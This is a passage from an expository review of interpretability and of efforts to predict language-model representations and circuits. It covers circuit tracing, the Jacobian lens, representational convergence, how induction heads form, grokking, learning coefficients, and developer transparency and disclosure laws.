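Circuit tracing tries to show how features produce one another. In a common version, researchers replace the model's feed-forward layers with sparse dictionaries that imitate their outputs, and hold the attention weights fixed. Each feature's direct effect on a later one is roughly its strength times the weight of the link between them. If "spider" has strength 3 and its link to "eight" has weight 0.5, "spider" contributes 1.5 to "eight". Working backwards from the answer "eight" might give a graph in which "webs" leads to "spider", and "spider" and "legs" both lead to "eight".

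This graph would describe only one prompt, and any faults in the dictionaries would carry over to it. Anything the dictionaries fail to reproduce would remain as unexplained error. Because the method holds the attention weights fixed, the graph also wouldn't explain why the model moved information from "webs" to the end of the prompt. The graph is best treated as a hypothesis, which researchers can test by suppressing "spider" in the original model and checking whether "8" becomes less likely.

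### Unspoken concepts in Claude

Gurnee and colleagues found "spider" with a method they call the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they calculated how a tiny change in the activation at one position would change the final layer's activations at that position and later ones. They averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts to get a table of numbers, J. Multiplying an activation by J and then applying the model's usual output step gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those the activation tends to make the model say, now or later, across many contexts.

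The researchers tested 50 prompts that required an unstated intermediate fact. Swapping that fact for another produced the matching new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. They then built probes for the intermediate facts without using the lens, split each probe into a part made of lens directions and a remainder, and swapped each part separately on 90 prompts.

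| Part swapped | Share of the probe's variance | Answers that changed as predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Lens directions | 10–15% | 61% |
| Remainder | 85–90% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the lens part held at its original values | 85–90% | 6% |

Most of what the probes detected had little effect of its own on the answer, so a theory that predicted a probe's accuracy could still fail to explain how the model produced the answer.

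Removing the ten strongest lens directions at each position, across a wide band of layers, reduced accuracy on the two-step questions almost to zero. It hardly affected accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions or on judging whether a text was positive or negative. Performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when Claude wrote out its working, presumably because the written steps replaced some of the internal ones.

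Gurnee and colleagues compare these representations to the "global workspace" of neuroscience, a small store of information that many processes in the brain can use. The interventions support the narrower claim that Claude holds some intermediate results in a form close to words and uses them to reach its answers. The lens can only identify concepts that are single tokens. Its output is also mostly meaningless in the first third of the layers, which may be a limit of the lens or a property of the model.

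*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) describes a partial replication on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, by Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, and two colleagues. They reproduced the multilingual results, and Nanda considers the core claims confirmed. On two-step factual questions, however, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate fact, so the overlap explanation has not been ruled out for that model. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, which Nanda thinks could be because the replication had mistakes or because the model was weaker.

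A theory based on the design factors would have to predict when these representations appear. Gurnee and colleagues found them in a model that had only been pretrained, but don't know how early in pretraining they form or how they depend on model size.

### What counts as a feature

Researchers have no agreed formal definition of a feature. Some use the word for a property of the input, such as being about an animal, others for a direction in the activations, and others for whatever a sparse autoencoder finds. These can come apart. In the absorption example, "animal" is a property of the input and a direction in the model, but the autoencoder doesn't report it for spiders. In practice, most work relies on four assumptions:

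| Assumption | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: a feature is a direction | Swapping "spider" and "ant" along two directions changed "8" to "6" | Networks that add on a clock face place numbers around a circle, which needs two dimensions |
| Local: a feature has an identifiable place in the model | As Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers | Neurons and attention heads mix features, and some representations may span several layers |
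| Sparse: few features are active at once | About 25 lens directions typically stand out from chance | They explain at most 10% of the variance in activations |
| Compositional: a feature keeps its meaning in new combinations | Replacing "France" with "China" changed the answers about capital, language and continent to match | Over 16 kinds of question, such swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength |

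The evidence against compositionality is weaker than it looks, because most of the failures came where the lens had barely detected the original concept. Results were especially poor for number words, and the model may represent small numbers in a way that the lens misses. The evidence for sparsity is also limited, and autoencoders can't add much to it because their training penalty forces the features they find to be sparse.

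Even if all four assumptions held, a list of active features would be incomplete. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could describe a spider with eight legs or eight spiders with missing legs, and the lens doesn't show how the concepts fit together.

### Comparing two models

A theory might predict that two models will develop similar representations. To test this, researchers give both models the same inputs and compare how close the inputs' representations are to each other within each model. For example, if a sentence about spiders lies close to one about ants in the first model, they check whether it also does in the second. Comparing the two models' activations number by number wouldn't work, because the models may have different widths and the order of the neurons is arbitrary.

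In 2024, Huh and colleagues used this approach to argue for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that models' representations become more alike as the models improve, even between language and vision models. They gave captions to language models and the matching pictures to vision models, and found that better language models had representations more similar to those of the vision models.

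In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) repeated the comparison with 1,024 image–text pairs and 204 pairs of models. They found that two features of larger models can raise similarity scores even when the representations have nothing in common.

The first is width. A popular measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares two representations by the pattern of similarities each gives among the inputs. For two unrelated sets of random vectors of width d and n inputs, a simple version of CKA gives a score of about d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, the score is about 0.5 at a width of 1,024 and 0.8 at a width of 4,096. Real activations are less random, but the score expected by chance still grows with width.

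Depth has a similar effect, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers that could match by chance, while two 48-layer models have 2,304.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by repeatedly shuffling the pairs, so that captions no longer matched their pictures, and recalculating the best match each time. They then rescaled the true score so that 0 means no better than a high score from shuffled data and 1 means perfect agreement. If that high score is 0.5, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2. The table shows how closely each measure followed the language models' ability before and after the correction.

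| Measure | What it compares | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | All similarities among the inputs | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | The overall shape, after rotating one set to fit the other | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Which 10 inputs are closest to each input | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |
| CKNNA | Similarities among near neighbours only | About 0.87 | About 0.87 |

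The nearest-neighbour measure kept its trend after the correction because width hardly affects this measure. For two unrelated models of any width, on average 10/1,023, or about 1%, of each input's ten nearest neighbours match. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree on which inputs are close together but not on the distances between them. A version of CKA that responds only to short distances showed no agreement after the correction.

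*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replies that this comparison mixes up two distinctions, one between local and global structure and the other between which inputs are related and how far apart they are. After separating the two, it finds that agreement between models about which inputs are related grows with model capacity at both local and global scales. The trend flattens as the measure requires closer agreement on distances. Both studies therefore find little convergence in exact distances, but they disagree about whether convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods.

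Which activations are compared may also matter. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that the representations of language and vision models approximately match after a rotation when compared through the Jacobian lens. A rotation preserves distances, so the part of the activations the lens picks out may agree more closely across models than the whole. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) finds that four studies using different criteria reached conflicting conclusions about the same models. A prediction that representations will converge is testable only if it specifies the measure, the correction for chance and the activations to compare.

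Similar representations also don't guarantee similar mechanisms. The "clock" and "pizza" networks of Zhong and colleagues both arrange numbers around a circle, so comparing neighbours could make the networks look nearly identical even though they add the numbers in different ways.

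## Predicting which internal mechanisms form

Nobody can yet take a model's architecture and training data and list the circuits that training will produce. Researchers have come closest with induction heads, which let a transformer continue a pattern that has already appeared in its input.

### How an induction head works

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, use the opening of a Harry Potter book as one of their examples. The passage mentions "Mrs Dursley" twice and later reaches the word "Mrs" again. Two attention heads in different layers work together to predict "Dursley":

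1. At every token, a head in an earlier layer attends to the token just before it and copies information about that token into the current vector. The vector at "Dursley" now also records that "Mrs" came before it.
2. At the later "Mrs", a head in a later layer attends to positions that record "Mrs" as the previous token. This leads it to "Dursley", which it copies, making "Dursley" more probable as the next token.

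The second of these, the induction head, follows the same procedure for any pair of tokens, so a model can use it to repeat a random sequence that never appeared in its training data. Researchers detect induction heads by showing a model a random sequence twice and measuring how much attention each head gives, during the second showing, to the token that followed the current one the first time.

Some heads that pass this test do more than copy. In a model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found one head that also matched words between English, French and German. Another matched lines of text that followed the same template, putting about 65% of its attention on the right ones.

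### Why one layer is not enough

An attention head computes how much weight to give a token from only the vectors at that token and at the current position. In the first layer, the vector at "Dursley" contains nothing about the "Mrs" before it, so a head there can't select the token that follows "Mrs".

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) turned this into a proof in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*. Their input is a list of pairs, each a label followed by a 0 or a 1. One label is a question mark, the rest are zeros, and the input ends with another question mark. The correct output is the digit that followed the first question mark. In a one-layer transformer, the attention that the final token gives to each digit can't depend on the label before it. The layer therefore combines the digits the same way wherever the first question mark is, and the result has to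 preserve every digit because any of them might be the answer.

A single layer with h heads, vectors of length m and p bits of precision can pass on roughly h × m × p bits. This product therefore has to grow in proportion to the length of the input. With two layers, h and m can stay fixed while p grows only as the logarithm of the length. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers are also enough when the model has to match the last several tokens instead of just one.

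These proofs explain why one-layer models lack induction heads, but they did not predict it, because researchers had already noticed it. Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each head could blend a token's key (the vector that other positions match against) with the previous token's key, which does the first head's job without an extra layer. They predicted that if induction heads drive in-context learning, one-layer models would now acquire it and deeper models might acquire it sooner. Both happened, which supports the explanation. Allen-Zhu's Canon layers also mix information from neighbouring tokens, which may be part of the reason they help.

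### When induction heads form

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss was on the 500th token of a passage than on the 50th. Early in training, the difference was less than 0.15 nats. It rose to roughly 0.4 nats between about 2.5 billion and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed there. Models of very different sizes ended up with about the same value, except those with one layer. Induction heads appeared during the same period, and the training loss curve had a bump there.

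Timing alone can't show that the heads caused the improvement. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) links a sudden fall in loss to induction circuits in a small transformer. Cutting the first layer's direct route to the output, while leaving the circuit intact, lowered the model's accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. Olsson and colleagues did no removal experiments on large models, and they describe their evidence for those models as mainly correlational.

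Other studies saw induction heads form after as few as 64 million tokens. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, explain much of this variation with a formula for the number of parameter updates, U, before the heads appear:

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62).

B is the number of sequences in each training batch and C is the number of tokens in each sequence. The formula gives these values:

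| Sequences per batch | Tokens per sequence | Updates before the heads form | Tokens processed by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 27 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 46 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 407 million |

With larger batches, the heads therefore form after fewer updates but more tokens. Model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters, although Aoyama and colleagues trained only the models up to 350 million themselves and used public Pythia models for the rest. The list of design factors leaves out some training settings, including batch size, so a forecast from the listed factors alone would miss the effect of batch size.

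The predicted and observed numbers of tokens had a correlation of 0.986. This somewhat overstates how well the formula predicts, because both numbers include the batch size and sequence length by construction. The formula is also a fitted curve whose exponents were not derived from theory.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) give a derivation for a much simpler case in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. Their model receives a list of items and labels, then has to output the label of one of the items. It has two attention layers and 28D² parameters, where D is the length of the vectors for items and labels, so it has 114,688 parameters when D = 64. The researchers prove that if all the parameters start at zero and the data has no preferred direction, 19 numbers describe the model throughout training, whatever the value of D.

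In experiments, only three of the 19 numbers became large. These three set how strongly each label attends to the item before it, how strongly the final item attends to the matching label, and how strongly the model outputs the label it has retrieved. Together they make an induction head. When Muşat and colleagues allowed only those three numbers to change, the head formed slightly sooner. They prove that the three always emerge in the same order and that the total time grows as the square of the context length, so doubling a long list of pairs makes the head take about four times as long to form.

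This passes the derivation test for the small model, but the derived law would have predicted the opposite effect for a real language model trained on ordinary text, where longer sequences reduced the number of updates needed. Aoyama and colleagues discuss a similar conflict with another artificial task. A longer sequence of ordinary text gives the model more tokens per update and more repeated pairs to learn from, while in the artificial tasks it mainly adds wrong items to search through.

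### The data that produces them

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, studied which training data leads a model to use its context. They trained transformers on sequences of eight labelled handwritten characters followed by a ninth to label. Each kind of character kept the same label throughout training, so a model could either memorise the labels or copy the label from the same character earlier in the sequence. They tested for in-context learning with new characters and randomly assigned labels, which a model could get right only by looking back.

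In-context learning required data that was bursty, meaning that a character tended to occur several times in one sequence, and that also contained many rare kinds of character. When 90% of sequences were bursty, raising the number of kinds from 100 to 1,600 improved in-context learning and weakened memorisation. Recurrent networks with the same number of parameters did not learn in context from the same data. Ordinary text has both properties. For example, a rare surname may be absent from thousands of documents and then appear twenty times in one.

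Skewed frequencies allowed in-context learning and memorisation to coexist but, contrary to a common view, didn't strengthen in-context learning. When every kind of character was equally common, the models learned in context but memorised nothing. Making some kinds much more common weakened in-context learning and improved memory for the common ones. Both abilities were strong when a character's frequency was roughly proportional to one over its frequency rank, which is close to the pattern in many languages.

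Chan and colleagues measured an ability and did not look for the heads behind it. Aoyama and colleagues looked for the heads directly, in 60 small models trained on artificial text built from real word-pair statistics. They varied how often a token reappeared after an earlier pair (A, B, …, A), which they call frequency, and how often B then followed again, which they call reliability. Their fitted boundary for induction heads is

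reliability = 0.156 × frequency^−0.378.

B has to follow about 37% of the time if 10% of tokens are repeats of this kind, and about 89% of the time if only 1% are. Reliability matters more than the total number of repeated pairs. With a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, 3% of tokens completed a repeated pair, and induction heads formed. With the two values swapped, the share was the same but no induction heads formed, presumably because copying B would usually have been a mistake.

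In further tests on fully artificial data, skewed frequencies and categories of similar words mattered only close to the boundary. This result is especially useful for a theory based on design factors, because researchers can count repeated pairs in a text before training a model. The boundary comes from a two-layer model and 64-token sequences, so its constants may not hold elsewhere.

### Representations derived from the data

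Researchers found induction heads first and explained them later. In a few other cases, they calculated what a model should represent and then checked its activations.

In 2024, Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on symbols from artificial processes with hidden states. Predicting such a process well requires tracking how likely each hidden state is. Suppose a machine prints "x" 80% of the time in state A and 20% of the time in state B, and has a 10% chance of switching states after each symbol. Someone who starts out thinking the states equally likely and sees an "x" should put the probability of A at 80%, or 74% after allowing for a switch. A second "x" raises the 74% to 84%, again allowing for a switch. Anyone who knows these rules can calculate the probability of each state after any sequence of symbols.

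With three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle. For one of the processes, the possible beliefs form a fractal. Shai and colleagues computed this fractal, used linear regression to look for it in the transformer's residual stream, and found a close match. In another process, some beliefs lead to the same prediction for the next symbol but to different predictions for later ones. Although the model was trained only to predict the next symbol, it represented these beliefs differently, and so stored information about later symbols. The researchers had to combine several layers to see this.

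The shape followed from the data alone, so this is one of the best results on the derivation test for internal structure. But this kind of regression only shows that information can be read out of the model, not that the model uses it. The calculation also requires knowing the hidden process behind the data, which nobody knows for English.

Researchers already knew that language models arrange the months in a circle. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) show that this circle follows from a symmetry in statistics that can be measured in real text. The symmetry is that how often two months occur together depends only on how far apart they are in the year.

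An invented example shows why. Give each pair of months a score of 3 if they are the same month, 2 if they are one month apart, and so on down to −3 for six months apart. Because the score f(d) depends only on the distance d, the table of scores splits exactly into waves around the year. A wave with k cycles has strength

λ_k = Σ f(d) cos(2πkd/12),

where the sum covers all twelve distances around the year. The wave with one cycle has a strength of 14.9 and the next strongest, with three cycles, only 2.0. A word embedding model, which gives each word one fixed vector, has limited room and learns the strongest patterns. The one-cycle wave comes in a cosine and a sine version, so month i gets the coordinates cos(2πi/12) and sin(2πi/12), which is a point on a circle.

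The theory also explains why models place historical years on a smooth curve and why linear probes can read the latitude and longitude of cities. Its predictions match large text embedding models and large language models, but the proof covers only word embedding models. The circle of months remained even after the researchers removed every sentence in which two month names occurred together. They explain this with a hidden variable that controls many words at once. For months, that might be the season, since "January" and "December" both occur near "snow" even if they never occur together.

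*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument to other symmetries. It derives that the embeddings of stars and other celestial objects form a sphere, a structure researchers had recently discovered in language models. Like the result for months, this explains a known structure. A forecast would specify the shape formed by a set of words before anyone had examined their geometry.

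### Modular addition and grokking

The same mathematics applies to the remainder sums that Zhong and colleagues used. Adding one to a and subtracting one from b leaves a + b unchanged, and on a clock face with p numbers, waves again describe this symmetry. A network can store the cosine and sine of 2πka/p for a few values of k and combine them with those for b to get the angle for a + b. It then scores each possible answer c by

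cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

which is largest when c is correct. With p = 113 and k = 1, the correct answer beats its neighbours by only 0.0015. Adding up the scores for several values of k makes the gap much larger.

Here the discovery came before the theory. Researchers noticed that small networks trained on such sums sometimes "grok", meaning they memorise the training examples, do badly on new ones for a long time, then suddenly get nearly all of them right. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed a one-layer transformer that had grokked and found the waves inside it. They then examined its earlier checkpoints and found that the wave-based circuit had been growing steadily long before the test score improved. Zhao calls this "hidden progress". It could have served as an early warning, but the researchers needed the finished network to know what to measure.

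Symmetry explains why these networks use waves as their representation. It doesn't determine which values of k a network will use, which differ between random seeds, or whether its mechanism will be the clock or the pizza method.

### How far mechanisms recur

If every training run produced different circuits, there would be little to predict. The broad course of learning, at least, is very regular. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined over 1,400 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They included transformers, Mamba and RWKV, a modern recurrent network. Every model went through the same phases:

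| Phase | What the model's predictions follow |
|---|---|
| 1 | How common each word is overall |
| 2 | Increasingly, which words tend to follow the preceding few |
| 3 | A mixture that changes only slowly |

A formula based on a word's frequency, its probability after the previous four words and its similarity in meaning to the context explained 86% to 98% of the variation in predictions at the end of the first phase. It still explained at least half at the end of training, even for the largest models. Three architectures trained on the same text in the same order made predictions that correlated at 0.93 or more from step 80 onwards.

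The timing of the phases was less regular. Larger Pythia models generally entered them earlier than smaller ones, but in a pair of GPT-2 models the larger one entered them later. The phases are also patterns in behaviour and reveal little about circuits, since Mamba and RWKV went through them without attention heads. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the task of predicting the next word may itself force models through these phases.

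Evidence is mixed on whether circuits form predictably. Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in transformers of every size they examined, except those with only one layer. Tigges and colleagues reported in 2024 that circuits for several simple tasks appeared after similar numbers of tokens in Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. During training, one head sometimes replaced another, but the overall method stayed the same. But chance determined which of two methods formed in the modular addition networks and in the models that Li, Guo and Andreas trained to track rearranged objects.

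A plausible explanation is that mechanisms recur when one solution is much easier to learn than any other. For example, copying a repeated pair needs only two attention heads and helps predict a lot of text. When two methods are about equally easy to learn, small differences in the initial weights can determine which one the model learns. To predict a circuit, a theorist would therefore have to compare how quickly training finds each alternative, including ones nobody has thought of.

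### Watching structure form during training

Researchers in developmental interpretability try to detect when new structure appears during training, without knowing beforehand what it will be. Barez and colleagues list the field as one of six main orientations in interpretability research. The field's best-known tool is the local learning coefficient, λ, which measures how precisely a model's parameters must be set to keep the loss low.

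Around a trained model is a region of parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the model's own. As ε shrinks, the region's volume shrinks roughly as ε^λ. If a single parameter w has loss w², the region runs from −√ε to √ε, so λ is ½. If the loss is w⁴, it is flatter near the minimum and λ is ¼. Adding a second parameter that has no effect doubles the parameter count but leaves λ unchanged. A larger λ therefore indicates a more complex solution. In large networks, where the volume can't be measured directly, researchers move the parameters randomly around their trained values and measure how much the loss rises on average.

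λ tends to alternate between rapid change and plateaus when it is calculated at many checkpoints. In 2024, Hoogland and colleagues used these plateaus to divide the training of a two-layer language model into stages. The model first learned common pairs of tokens, then longer sequences. It then formed heads that attend to the previous token, and finally induction heads. The comparison of four seeds in *Embryology of a Language Model* comes from the same research programme.

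The underlying theory does make a prediction. For n training examples, it says that an ideal Bayesian learner will favour the solution with the lowest value of

nL + λ ln n,

where L is the average training loss per example. Suppose a complex solution has a loss 0.01 nats lower than a simple one, but its λ is 20 higher. The simple solution wins until there are about 20,000 examples, then the complex one takes over. This gives a reason for simple structures to come first and for changes to be abrupt. But developers train models by gradient descent, which need not behave like a Bayesian learner, and computing the switching point requires the loss and λ of both solutions. In language models, the method has so far mostly detected changes that had already happened, leaving researchers to work out afterwards what had formed.

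### From a mechanism to a capability

If we know that a model has induction heads, we can make some definite predictions about its behaviour, including its mistakes. In the Harry Potter passage, the third "Mrs" is followed by "Potter". Olsson and colleagues found that their model became worse at predicting that word once its induction heads had formed, as we would expect from a mechanism that copies "Dursley" from earlier in the passage.

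Predictions about broader abilities are less certain. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) disabled every induction head in three language models and tested whether they could learn the pattern in an artificial sequence. The models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters then performed no better than chance, while disabling the same number of other heads did little harm. The model with 3 billion parameters got much worse but stayed above chance, so it had some other way of doing part of the task. Yin and Steinhardt, cited by Aoyama and colleagues, attribute the learning of tasks from a few examples to a different set of heads. Someone who knew only that a model had induction heads could predict that it would repeat a phone number, but not whether it could learn an unfamiliar classification task from its prompt.

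In all the successful cases, the researchers knew what structure to expect. Shai and colleagues built the hidden process themselves, Muşat and colleagues designed a task with one obvious solution, and Karkada and colleagues chose words whose relationships follow a calendar or a map. No one has such a description of the trillions of tokens a frontier model learns from. The model may also contain several circuits for the same job, and it then goes through post-training, which none of these theories covers. To forecast from the training data whether a model will be able to find security flaws in software, researchers would first have to identify which regularities in the text that ability depends on, as they can for the months of the year.

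## Getting evidence when models are closed and soon replaced

To test a prediction about a language model, researchers have to know how its developer built it. They need the number of parameters and training tokens to apply a scaling law. They need the training text to calculate an exponent from its statistics, or to check whether the model saw the test questions during training. To test predictions about mechanisms, they need the training settings, since batch size affects when induction heads form. They also need checkpoints saved during training, because a finished model doesn't show when a circuit appeared.

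The companies with the most capable models publish little about their architecture, size or training data. In 2020, OpenAI gave GPT-3's size and the share of its training data that came from each source. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, it withheld the architecture, size, hardware, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety. Scholars have since had to guess at such details. Ladyman and Nefdt, in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, write that GPT-4 "is assumed to have over 175 billion parameters", while other unofficial estimates go up to about 1.8 trillion.

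### What developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose about their main model. The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions, while AI21 Labs scored 66, Amazon 39, DeepSeek 32 and Alibaba 26. xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14.

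The fall in the average exaggerates the change, because Wan and colleagues kept only nine indicators unchanged and made several others stricter. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%.

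Many of the indicators cover usage policies, whistleblower protection and other topics that don't help a theorist. The table lists the ones that do help, with counts taken directly or calculated from the published scores.

| Information | Use in testing a theory | Companies disclosing it, out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Size and basic architecture | Gives N for a scaling law | 6 |
| Detailed architecture | Shows which fitted constants might apply | 5 |
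| Amount of training data | Gives D for a scaling law | 5 |
| Mix of subjects in the data | Needed to predict particular abilities | 1 or 2 |
| Compute used in the final run | Checks the figures for N and D | 2 |
| Training code | Contains the learning rate and other settings | 1 |
| Final weights | Needed to look for features and circuits | 5 |
| Overlap between training data and tests | Shows whether a score is trustworthy | 0 |

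The index has no indicator for intermediate checkpoints. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each scored at most 3 of the 34 points for data, compute and other resources, and OpenAI and Google scored zero for information about the model itself. Wan and colleagues note that developers disclose the least about compute for the models thought to have used the most of it.

Publishing a model's weights doesn't make up for withholding its training data. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta released their models' weights, so anyone can search those models for circuits, but nobody outside the companies can trace a circuit back to the text that produced it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires.

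Wan and colleagues suggest that companies disclose little about data because of copyright lawsuits, and little about compute because they see it as a competitive advantage. They still attribute most of the variation in disclosure to choice, since IBM earned all 34 points for data and other resources while Mistral and Midjourney earned none. The comparison is a little unfair because IBM probably has less to lose by describing a model so far from the frontier. IBM puts the total cost of its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model at $10 million.

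### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market, including an open one, to publish a summary of the content used to train it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the duty began on 2 August 2025 and the Commission's AI Office could enforce it from 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the duty began have until August 2027 to comply. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

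These summaries are much too vague for forecasting. In the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), a provider reports the amount of text by ticking one of three boxes: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. With the 2024 constants for the Chinchilla formula, the data term in the predicted loss falls from 1.06 nats at the bottom of the middle range to 0.04 at the top. By comparison, the formula's predicted losses for Chinchilla and Gopher differ by only 0.03 nats.

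The notice also says that providers need not disclose the exact mix of sources. They must name the large public datasets they used and list the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped, by amount of content. For data licensed from rightsholders, they only have to say that they used some and whether it was text, images or something else. These disclosures are useless for scaling laws, since the Commission designed the template mainly to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights while protecting trade secrets. The Act separately requires providers to keep technical documentation, including the architecture, parameter count and training compute, and to give it to the AI Office on request. Regulators may therefore be able to test predictions that independent researchers can't.

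Developers have been slow to comply. In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched exhaustively for summaries and found five (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). Their work led to the AI Accountability Lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, which now has 80 summaries and a preliminary list of 46 models that seem to need one but lack it. On the tracker, the summary for GPT-6 Astra has a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and the one for Claude Fable 5.1 has a C and a D+. Small developers of open models, such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative, got the best grades.

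The lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that most providers said they had used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without giving the version. Researchers therefore can't reconstruct the text, even though anyone can download the archive. At that point, no provider had listed the websites it scraped, although the template asks for them.

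A similar law took effect in California in January 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2026) thinks it reaches well beyond the largest developers. But the first disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic contained only broad descriptions, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026).

### Models that disappear or change

In 2026, Epoch AI found that models had led its Capabilities Index for a median of about seven weeks. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* counts 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, or almost one a week. Researchers who submit a paper in May to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, don't present it until December, and at Epoch's median rate the lead changes about four times in between. The transparency index assessed each company's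 flagship model as of May 2025, but by the time the index came out in December, OpenAI had replaced o3 with GPT-5.

An outdated model is still a good test case for a general theory as long as people can run it, because the theory should apply to old models as well as new ones. In 2025 and 2026, for example, researchers used the Pythia models from 2023 to study scaling exponents, induction heads and the phases of training.

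When a company withdraws or alters a model, researchers may no longer be able to repeat experiments that used it. In March 2023, OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would shut off Codex, a programming model that about a hundred research papers had used. After protests, it kept Codex available to researchers through a special programme, without which nobody could have repeated those papers' experiments.

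It is harder to notice when a model has been altered. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and found that its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones had fallen from 84% to 51%. The June version was also less likely to reason step by step when asked to, so it may still have been able to identify primes but stopped using the method that helped it do so. Outsiders couldn't determine whether this was the case because only OpenAI knew what it had changed. Holtzman and colleagues add that closed models can give different answers to the same query even with settings that should make the output repeatable.

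Developers now often offer fixed, dated versions of their models, which solves the problem until they retire those versions. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but researchers can use those weights only if Anthropic gives them access.

Whole designs also get replaced. Holtzman and colleagues point out that transformers replaced language models built from LSTMs, such as ELMo, before anyone had properly explained how those models worked. Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, argues that this is normal, because a model can be useful long before anyone can explain it. A theorist who studies only the latest design will probably finish after it has been replaced. This is a good reason to look for regularities that hold across designs, such as the training phases that Michaelov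 and colleagues found in transformers, Mamba and RWKV.

### Who can pay for an experiment, and who would publish it

IBM's figures for Granite 3, quoted by Wan and colleagues, offer a rare basis for estimating what a controlled study would cost. IBM spent $10 million: $4 million on processing data, $2 million on searching for hyperparameters, $2 million on the final pretraining run and $2 million on post-training. Comparing two data mixes, with three random seeds for each, would take six pretraining runs, or $12 million, to test one prediction about one factor in an 8-billion-parameter model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, so the same test at that scale would cost over $600 million.

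University groups therefore run their interventions on much smaller models, where the choice of random seed can hide the effect they are looking for. Large companies can afford bigger experiments and run many while developing a model, but they have commercial reasons to keep the results private. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun holding back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months.

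Companies may thus know more than they publish, but it is unclear whether any of them has a theory. OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4 came from fitted curves rather than a theory. That is weak evidence about what companies know in 2026, but there isn't much better evidence either way.

Academic researchers have their own reasons to avoid this work. In 2022, Abeba Birhane and colleagues examined 100 highly cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML and found that performance and novelty were among the values the papers appealed to most. Checking another group's prediction on a three-year-old model offers little of either. Such work can still matter a great deal, as when Besiroglu and colleagues found the error in the Chinchilla fit using only a published graph.

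### What outsiders can study instead

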